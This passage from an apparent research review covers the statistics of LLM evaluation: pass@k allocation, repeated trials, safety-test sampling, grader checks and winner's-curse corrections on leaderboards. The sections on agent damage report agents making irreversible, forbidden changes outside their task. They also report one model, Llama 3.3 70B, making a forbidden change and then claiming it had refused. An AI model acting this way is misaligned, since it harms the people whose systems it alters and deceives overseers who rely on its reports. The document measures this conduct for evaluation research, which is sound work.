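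Kazdan and colleagues derive that, for a simple estimate of pass@k and known success probabilities, a problem with success probability *p* should receive trials in proportion to √[*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>2*k*−1</sup>]. This is largest at *p* = 1/(2*k*). For *k* = 256, the most trials should therefore go to problems that the model solves about once in 512 attempts. On such problems, a lucky guess, a lenient test or a solution remembered from the training data can decide the result, and more trials will reproduce these errors instead of averaging them out.

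Sampling settings also matter more at this scale. Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1, while the trained model hardly changed. They used 0.6 for both. Trained models also give less varied answers at the same temperature, which could by itself lower pass@k. To test this, they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

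## Repeated trials as a test for systematic failure

Developers also need to know whether a failure on an individual case will recur, because recurring failures are worth investigating and one-offs usually aren't. The obvious check is to repeat the case. A single pass in a few repeats can show that the failure was random, since it proves that the method can pass. If all the repeats fail, that is much weaker evidence that the failure is systematic.

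### No passes in n trials

On a case with success probability *p*, all *n* trials fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as *p* rises. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which it has fallen to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is a one-sided 95% limit, so an evaluator who follows the rule will set it below the true success probability at most 5% of the time. The table also gives the chance that a case the method can pass fails every trial.

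| Trials, all failed | Upper limit on *p* | Chance of this if *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | almost 0 | 0.1% | 4% |

After three failures in a row, the method might still pass the case more than half the time. Ten failures in a row rule out a success probability of one in two, but not one in five. The evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on this probability below 5%.

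If a developer reruns a case because it failed, that first failure shouldn't count towards *n*.

The limit uses only one case's results, so it doesn't give the probability that the failure is systematic, which also depends on how common systematic failures are on the benchmark. Of method A's 300 invented cases, 120 never pass, 60 always pass and 120 are coin flips. The table shows how many of the coin flips seem to never pass or always pass.

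| Trials per case | Cases with no passes | Of these, really coin flips | Cases with only passes | Of these, really coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 135 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| 5 | 124 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 |

After three trials of method A, 89% of the cases that never passed are systematic failures, although the upper limit on each one's success probability is 63%. Among the cases that always passed, 20% have a success probability of only 50%. Method D, which passes every case 40% of the time, would also leave about 65 cases without a pass after three trials, none of them systematic failures. Three trials work tolerably well for A only because it has no cases with a low but nonzero success probability, such as 0.1, which are the hardest to tell from systematic failures.

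### Always, sometimes and never

Real agents often pass many cases every time and fail many others every time. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent passed 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time. It passed 21 of the other 45 between two and six times. The published totals imply that, of the remaining 24 tasks, it passed 15 or 16 seven times and the other 8 or 9 once.

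Each of the 28 tasks failed all eight trials, which still allows any one of them a success probability of up to 31%. The group's average can be estimated more precisely. A task with success probability *p* passes exactly once in *n* trials with probability *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so dividing the number of tasks that did so by *n* estimates how many tasks fail *n* − 1 trials and then pass the next. Here, 8 or 9 tasks passed exactly once in eight trials, which gives an estimate of about one task. If Shen and colleagues ran the agent once more, about one of the 28 tasks would probably pass, so the group's average success probability is around 4%. Eight trials are enough to establish that most of these failures are close to systematic, but not to identify the exceptions.

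The small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent then ran four times each on the same tasks and solved 7 of the 83. The paper doesn't attribute these seven solutions to the modifications, because a task that an agent solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of staying unsolved in eight runs.

The numbers fit that explanation well. The changed agents passed 10 of their 664 runs on the 83 never-solved tasks, and those passes were spread over seven tasks. If the changes did nothing and 12 of the 83 tasks each had a one-in-ten chance of success per run, we would expect about ten passes spread over about seven tasks. The changes may still have had an effect on some tasks. Eight more runs of the unchanged agent on the 83 tasks would have been a direct control.

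Showing that a change fixed a particular case requires a large rise in its pass rate. With three trials before and three after, even going from no passes to three is not significant in Fisher's exact test, which compares two pass rates (p = 0.10). If the old version passed none of its trials, the new one has to pass at least four with five trials of each version, or at least five with ten of each. A developer who checks dozens of cases this way needs a stricter threshold, because some will improve by luck.

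### Three equal low scores

A score that repeats exactly looks like stronger evidence of a systematic failure than three ordinary failures. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser, with partial credit for each correct result. In one task, the agent had to approve an expense claim, record and pay the bill, and log the work in a third application. Three models each attempted the task three times.

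| Score | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third run | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, which Shi and colleagues suggest reflects "a deterministic failure mode". But Gemini also scored 0.10 on its first two runs, then scored 0.70 on its third. Six of the nine runs in the table scored 0.10. If all three models had the same two-in-three chance of scoring 0.10 on each run, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them did so three times in a row. These runs therefore don't establish that Doubao has a persistent problem with this task, though it may well have one.

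The repeated score of 0.10 adds little evidence, because the other two models also scored 0.10 when they did badly. It may just be the score an agent gets before reaching a common obstacle.

Partial scores are useful even on tasks that no model completes. The benchmark's strict rule requires every check to pass, so all nine of these runs are failures. Qwen's partial scores show that it sometimes completes most of the task, which three fail results would not show.

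### Varying the input

Repeating a case exactly can't reveal what about it causes the failure. If a model fails a problem about fractions ten times out of ten, it may be unable to multiply fractions, or it may fail only when one particular number appears. Changing the details of the problem distinguishes between these possibilities.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on nine templates based on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Each template has blanks for names, objects and numbers, which can be filled in to make about 100,000 versions of the problem. They stored 16 to 40 answers from each model to each version. The models got nearly all versions right, and the failures were often concentrated in versions that had one particular value in one of the blanks.

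| Model | Value | Share of failures on that template | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water | 86% | Converts the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | Works out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% | Miscalculates 35 × 43 |

Because the versions combine the values in all possible ways, the excess failures at one value can't be due to the other values it appears with. A developer who had only repeated the gpt-oss problem might have concluded that the model can't calculate a fraction of a fraction, even though it rarely fails with other fractions in the same template.

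Even the worst value may not cause a failure every time. If a blank had 20 possible values and the model failed 0.1% of all versions, a value responsible for 82% of the failures would still fail in only 1.6% of its own versions. Knowing which value is involved in most failures narrows the search for a cause, but the developer still has to examine the failing versions to find it, as with the product 35 × 43.

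To filter out random errors, Kim and colleagues drew several of the stored answers to each version and took the most common one. A version counted as a failure only if this answer was wrong or there was a tie. With 16 answers, and assuming a model's wrong answers to a problem are all the same, a version the model gets wrong 30% of the time fails the vote about 7% of the time, while one it gets wrong 70% of the time fails about 97% of the time. As the number of votes rose, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular values, as expected if voting removes random failures.

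The vote separates versions that the model usually gets wrong from those it usually gets right, which is a different boundary from the one used for systematic failures so far. A version with a success probability of 0.4 can therefore count as a consistent failure. Also, Qwen had only 16 stored answers per version, and the researchers drew the votes from that pool with replacement. If a version's pool happens to contain too many wrong answers, the version will look like a consistent failure however many votes they draw.

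The concentration also reduces the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. Testing versions at random spends most samples on problems the model gets right. Kim and colleagues instead used the *cross-entropy method*, which starts with random versions, notes which values occur in the failures, and then draws those values more often. After ten rounds, most samples came from the versions most likely to fail. To correct for this, they weighted each failure by its version's probability under even sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. A failure on a version drawn 50 times as often therefore counts one fiftieth as much. They also kept drawing a share of the versions evenly so that none was ignored.

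This method needed up to 156 times fewer test problems than uniform sampling for the same precision, but the typical reduction was far smaller. There was almost no reduction on one template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out. On another template, all the models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's estimated failure rate (0.061%) was more than twice gpt-oss's (0.025%).

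We don't know how far these results apply to larger models or other kinds of task. The method needs a template that produces thousands of problems with known answers, which is easy to write for arithmetic but hard for a software repository. A developer can still write variants of a problem by hand. If a model has failed a problem three times out of three, ten more repeats, if they all failed, would lower the upper limit on its success probability from 63% to 21%. The developer would usually learn more about what to fix by trying ten variants with different numbers, names or wording.

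### Rare failures in safety tests

In a safety test, a single failure can matter even if the model behaves well nearly every time. The same limit applies when passes and failures are swapped. After three safe answers to a prompt, the probability of an unsafe one could be as high as 63%, and after 100, it could be as high as 3%. At 3%, 100,000 uses of the prompt would produce about 3,000 unsafe answers.

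*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared results from 3 and 100 answers per prompt for four models at temperature zero. The roughly 90 prompts came from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark organized by risk category. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures at 100 answers than at 3. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

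*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a shorter version of the test, with about 225 prompts and three samples for each combination of prompt and model. Failures made up 14.4% of the answers, but 81.7% of the combinations had none. If every combination had the same 14.4% failure probability and the answers were independent, only 63% would have had none. Three samples are therefore enough to show that failures are concentrated on a minority of prompts, but not to identify those prompts reliably.

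The average failure rate has the same expected value whether the evaluator takes 3 samples per prompt or 100, but the number of prompts that have failed at least once grows with more samples. The shorter version also concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates how often failures occur, which is wrong for the average rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), a later study by the same author and a coauthor, shows the difference between the two measures. It tested two small models on 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, first with 5 answers per prompt and then with 150 new ones.

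| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 new answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five answers per prompt were plenty to estimate the overall failure rate, because the study pooled more than 28,000 answers. But five were too few to reveal about half of the prompts on which Qwen sometimes fails and more than two thirds of those on which Gemma does.

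Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. They trained a statistical model on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five answers, and tested it only on prompts it had not seen. Of the 10% of Qwen's apparently safe prompts that the statistical model ranked as riskiest, 40.8% later failed, 2.5 times the rate for all of Qwen's apparently safe prompts. The factor for Gemma was 1.9. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, with factors of 2.4 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma.

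Checking the riskiest cases is a good way to find more failures with a limited budget, but it does not show that the rest are safe. Checking the riskiest 10% found only a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures and a fifth of Gemma's.

### Agents that do damage on some runs

An agent that can change a company's database can do harm that a retry won't undo. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 office tasks, with 8 to 32 runs per task. A run counted as damaging if it made an irreversible change outside the task. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because a change needed a review board's approval.

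No combination of model and task caused damage on every run; the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest models in the test, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Khurdi reserved three models for a final test with rules fixed in advance. Five model-task pairs caused damage, at rates from 12.5% to 75%. If those are the true rates, one run per pair would miss the damage 57.5% of the time on average, three runs 28% and ten runs 7%. In an earlier group of 13 pairs, one run missed it 80% of the time. Khurdi concludes that testing before release can't certify such an agent. One clean run can't, but ten runs would catch most problems as frequent as these. The calculation leaves out pairs that fail too rarely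 to have shown any damage in the experiment, and ten runs would usually miss those.

The title's claim holds for these tasks, but the results are weak evidence about tasks in general. Khurdi applies the same formula with combinations as the trials. None of the five damaging combinations failed every time, so up to 1 − 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or 45%, of such combinations could still fail every time. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, because tasks that always or never cause damage would not have helped measure variation. An ordinary collection of office tasks might contain more failures that repeat every time.

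### Checking the grader

A case with no passes also needs a separate check that it can be passed. Before any agent ran, *Contain, Conform, Compare* graded each of its 580 programming tasks once with a known correct solution and once with no change to the code. The study dropped one task because the unchanged code passed. The known solutions passed on every task, so the 83 tasks that the agent never solved are solvable. Their tests could still reject other correct solutions, as the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified did.

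Graders can also miss failures. Khurdi compared the whole database before and after each run, while the benchmark's checks for the approval task covered only the entries that the task mentions. The checks recorded 21 of that task's 58 damaging runs as successes, and in all 21 the agent had changed something they didn't cover. The agent's messages would have been misleading too. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and said it had refused.

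In safety tests, the definition of a failure can matter more than the number of samples. At temperature zero, 5.4% of Gemma's answers in Broadwater's main test were harmful, compared with 1.3% of GPT-OSS's, a ratio of about 4. Counting every answer in which the model failed to refuse raised the ratio to 11. Also counting gibberish as a failure lowered it to 2.5, because 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish.

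Rare grading errors also accumulate when the evaluator looks for at least one failure in many trials. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that never produces an unsafe answer still has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in 150 answers. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's apparently safe prompts that later failed. Only 3.8% of Gemma's did, which suggests that false alarms were much rarer than one in 1,000, at least on its answers, but the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200. A person should read the hidden failures before anyone treats them as real.

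### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can show why a case keeps failing if the reader can tell the decisive mistake from the harmless ones. To distinguish them, Shen and colleagues restarted their agent many times from each of several intermediate points in 47 failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded. If the success rate drops sharply after a step, that step probably caused the failure.

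They also looked for a point of no return, the earliest step from which the upper limit on the success probability stays below 15%. This takes the limit for repeated failures and applies it within a single run. The failure was still avoidable before that step but is close to systematic after it, even on a task the agent often passes.

Four language models then read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured success rate did not drop. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because with 16 continuations before and after a step, a true drop of 10 percentage points would be measured as no drop more than a quarter of the time if the success rate is near 50%. But two of the models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so they often marked errors that the agent recovered from. A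 human reader marked a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs, yet the success rate didn't drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that this reader had marked.

Restarting at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step the models labeled as the first mistake slightly lowered it. The measurements required an average of 331 continuations per failed run, too many for routine use.

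Comparing several failed trials of the same case takes much less work. If Qwen converts the cup of water into teaspoons in every failed answer, the unit conversion is a good candidate for the cause, and a developer can test this by removing the cup from the problem. If each trial goes wrong in a different place, there may be no single fault to fix.

Failures on different test cases can also have the same cause. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same fault. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain they calculated for independent failures. A developer who groups failures only by which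 tests failed could therefore count one systematic fault several times.

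## Re-analyses of public leaderboards

Some leaderboards publish which cases each system passed as well as its total score. Researchers can use these records to study the noise in hundreds of systems without running any of them. Wang did this on the largest scale, using millions of individual results from leaderboards and other researchers, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models.

### A predictable amount of noise

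Wang's method, *all-pairs comparison*, calculates the paired standard error of the gap for every pair of models on a benchmark. These standard errors could vary widely, because the gap between two models that pass nearly the same cases is much less noisy than the gap between two that pass different ones. On most benchmarks, though, they depend almost entirely on the models' average score *m* and the number of cases *N*. With one trial per case, the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single model's score:

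standard error of the gap ≈ √[*m*(1 − *m*) / *N*]

By this rule, two agents that score around 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified must differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be significant. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, they must differ by almost 8 points. Readers can apply the rule without the case-level results. For the invented methods A and B, the rule gives a variance of 0.24 for the paired differences, close to the actual value of 0.238.

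If the two models' results were independent, the variance would be twice as large, so the rule implies that pairing halves the number of cases needed. This is close to the median factor of 2.15 that Kotawala found on a different leaderboard, where the factor for individual pairs ranged from 1.33 to 5.39.

Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model in which two LLMs have the same success probability *u* on each case. The difference between one trial of each then has a variance of 2*u*(1 − *u*), and all the noise in the gap is prediction noise. If *u* follows a beta distribution with parameters *m* and 1 − *m*, which puts most cases near 0 or 1, this variance averages exactly *m*(1 − *m*). This can't be the full explanation, because the rule also held on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, at a temperature of 0.2, where data noise was larger than prediction noise. Wang suggests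 that LLMs behave so uniformly because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

The gap is noisier than the rule predicts when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU. Wang's data also consist entirely of right-or-wrong results, and the analysis doesn't account for related cases, which would make the true noise larger.

### Averaging out the prediction noise

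Wang also separated data noise from prediction noise in datasets with several answers per question. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, data noise typically contributed less than half as much to the paired standard error as prediction noise did. At that ratio, running four trials per question instead of one would reduce the standard error of the gap between two models by more than a third. Prediction noise was usually larger on other benchmarks too, at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

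Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval and its 164 problems. The table applies to typical pairs of models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many trials averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many trials averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

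With pairing alone or averaging alone, the smallest significant gap is still at least 8 points, because each method leaves one kind of noise largely unreduced. Even the last row is somewhat optimistic for planning, because a true gap equal to the smallest significant gap would reach significance only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large.

A second example compares two training runs, A and B, that started from the same model. The developers tested both on SWE-bench Verified at regular intervals, and B scored higher throughout. This lead is weaker evidence than it looks on a graph, because every test used the same 500 tasks and so the graph can't show data noise. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved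 versions of the model) raised it to 3.5.

We would expect an increase of about this size, because the data part of the standard error was only a sixth of the prediction part. Averaging checkpoints also requires no extra testing if the developers have already tested them. However, the result applies to five slightly different models from each training run, and repeating either run could produce a different gap. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain. A significant gap between two trained models therefore doesn't prove that one training method is better.

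Wang recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, with several caveats. If A answers every question correctly 60% of the time and B 90% of the time, both could reach 100% by giving their most common answer, so B's 30-point lead may disappear in use. Where a program can check the answers, pass@k may matter more than the average, and the model with the lower average can have the higher pass@k. With enough trials, even a consistent difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so evaluators need a separate standard for how large a difference has to be to matter.

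### How many cases the published gaps need

Kotawala asked whether leaderboards have enough cases to support their rankings. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many cases a paired test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. If the benchmark has fewer cases, the pair is unresolved.

Of 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. The 0.46-point gap between Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B was on the edge of significance with 10,042 questions, and resolving it would have required 20,255. Correcting for the greater chance of a false alarm across 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved comparisons to 14.

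Kotawala also examined the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The table shows seven of these pairs. The last column allows for the possibility that a model's advantage is concentrated in certain subjects.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Questions only one model got right | Questions needed | Needed if subjects are a sample |
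|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 2,947 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 360 | 778 | 778 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 52 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 2,427 | 314,370 | about 1.1 million |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 2,888 | 2.7 million | about 31 million |

The gap between the models ranked 2 and 3 is similar to the gap between those ranked 5 and 6, but the second pair needs seven times as many questions because its models disagree far more often. The models ranked 2 and 3 appear from their names to be closely related. Wang's rule overstates the standard error for them by a factor of about 2.6, while for the models ranked 5 and 6 it is accurate to within about 5%. The rule is therefore too pessimistic for comparing two versions of one model, which is what many developers want to do.

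A pair of models can also count as "unresolved" when their difference is statistically significant. The models ranked 8 and 9 differ with a p-value of 0.008, but the benchmark has slightly fewer than the 13,086 questions needed to resolve them. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the measure contains no more information than the z-score. It mainly helps readers see how far a benchmark is from being able to distinguish two models.

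With the correction in the last column, six of the nine pairs are unresolved, up from four. The fourth-ranked model leads the next by 6.6 points, but much of that lead comes from particular subjects, and it might have been smaller with other subjects. Someone who cares only about these 14 subjects can ignore the correction.

An ordinary sample-size calculator can also underestimate how many questions a paired comparison needs. Distinguishing a model that scores 65% from one that scores 60% takes 1,028 questions if their results have a correlation of 0.3. Three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala checked return 736 questions per model for an unpaired test. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gives 515, about half the correct number.

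### The winner's curse

Tests of individual pairs don't correct for the top score on a leaderboard being too high on average. Although each system's score is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, the system that comes first is more likely to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose ten teams submit method A to the 300-case benchmark under different names, with one run each. Every submission has an expected score of 40%, but the highest of the ten scores will be about 42.8% on average. With a hundred submissions, the highest will be about 44.6% on average, which exceeds the 44% expected of the better method, B.

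The winner's score is inflated more when the competitors are close. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two systems with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse system won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 10 points apart, the bias was less than 0.01 points.

To estimate the bias on a real leaderboard, they repeatedly draw a random sample of its tasks and rank the systems on that sample. Each time, they record how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set of tasks. They average these differences and scale the result down, because the full set is less noisy, to get the correction. The samples are smaller than the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they use samples of 268. With samples of 500, a system that led an equally good one by chance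 on the original leaderboard would keep too much of that lead. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's average error was 1.41 points before correction, 0.46 after correction with full-size samples, and 0.21 with the smaller ones.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The largest correction was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 systems, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, which the correction reduced to 78.3%. Thirteen systems were too close to the leaders to separate from them.

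The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, but the records they beat were probably inflated too, so this comparison doesn't show whether the new leaders were better. A typical new record was still weak evidence of progress over the previous one, because a lead of 0.8 points is less than half a standard error by Wang's rule.

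To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They chose the winner on one half and compared its score there with its score on the other half.

| Average error of the winner's score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.96 points | 0.18 points |
| Average size over 14 benchmarks | 2.38 points | 0.73 points |

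The SWE-bench result is better than the method usually achieves. On the 50 instruction-following tasks of LiveBench, the error fell only from 7.8 to 3.2 points. For second place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction turned an overestimate of 0.66 points into an underestimate of 0.72. The errors before correction are larger than on the full leaderboards, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

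Removing the average bias doesn't make any one score accurate. In the simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, the root-mean-square error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. A developer with access to the winning system can do better by testing it again. Rerunning it on the same tasks removes the luck in its answers, and running it on new tasks also removes its luck with the tasks.

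### Repeated tuning on one benchmark

The winner's curse also affects a developer who tries many prompts on one benchmark and reports the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. Once the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts, SIREN takes questions that were not used in the search and randomly splits them in two, ten times. In each split, one part is used to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure the prompts' scores. The result is the weighted score averaged over the ten splits.

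SIREN was tested with 11 open models on MMLU-Pro's math and law questions, using two programs that search for prompts automatically. The best prompt's score was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference value, while SIREN's results stayed within 0.2 points of it.

However, the reference was the expected score of SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives the best prompt only slightly more weight than the others. If one of ten prompts scores 40% and the others 30%, the best one gets a weight of about 11%. Much of the difference therefore arises because the best prompt is actually better than average. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. With over 1,000 questions and a shortlist of six or ten prompts, there was little winner's curse to correct.

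SIREN's statistical guarantees hold only for a fixed shortlist and a rule that changes the weights smoothly. If the rule picks the top prompt, as most developers would, and several prompts are nearly tied, the 95% intervals contain the true value only 89.8% of the time. On the law questions, SIREN's estimate differed by 0.66 points from the result of its own rule on a separate test set. The method also doesn't cover a search that continues after the developer has seen the results. A simpler precaution is to set aside some questions until the search is over and test the chosen prompt on them once.

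### One stored result per case

The SWE-bench leaderboard, like most, stores one result per task for each system, so Wang could measure the total noise in its rankings but not divide it into data noise and prediction noise. Such records can show that a gap is too small to trust, but not whether more trials per task would make the comparison reliable or only more tasks would.

The same limit applies to the correction for the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues treat the published answers as fixed and say that variation from new answers needs a separate assessment. Their resampling includes some of this variation, because each task's result already reflects the luck in its answer. But it can't show how much of the 0.9-point inflation on SWE-bench Verified comes from lucky answers and how much from favorable tasks.

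It is even harder to tell from single results why an individual task failed, and combining results across systems helps only a little. All 173 systems had the same result on only 28 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On the other 472, a failure by one system could easily be random.

The published run may also be atypical, because a team could run its agent several times and submit only the best result. In the experiments that reran unchanged agents on SWE-bench Verified, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, the best of three runs would on average be about 1.3 points above the agent's mean score, and the best of ten about 2.3 points above it.

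Re-analysis can't detect whether a reported score is the best of several runs. Choosing the best run raises the expected score equally on both random halves of the benchmark, so comparing them shows nothing unusual. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their correction doesn't cover.

Wang recommends that leaderboards publish several answers per question. Two would be enough to separate data noise from prediction noise. To prevent teams from submitting only their best runs, leaderboard operators would have to run the systems themselves or require teams to declare their runs in advance.
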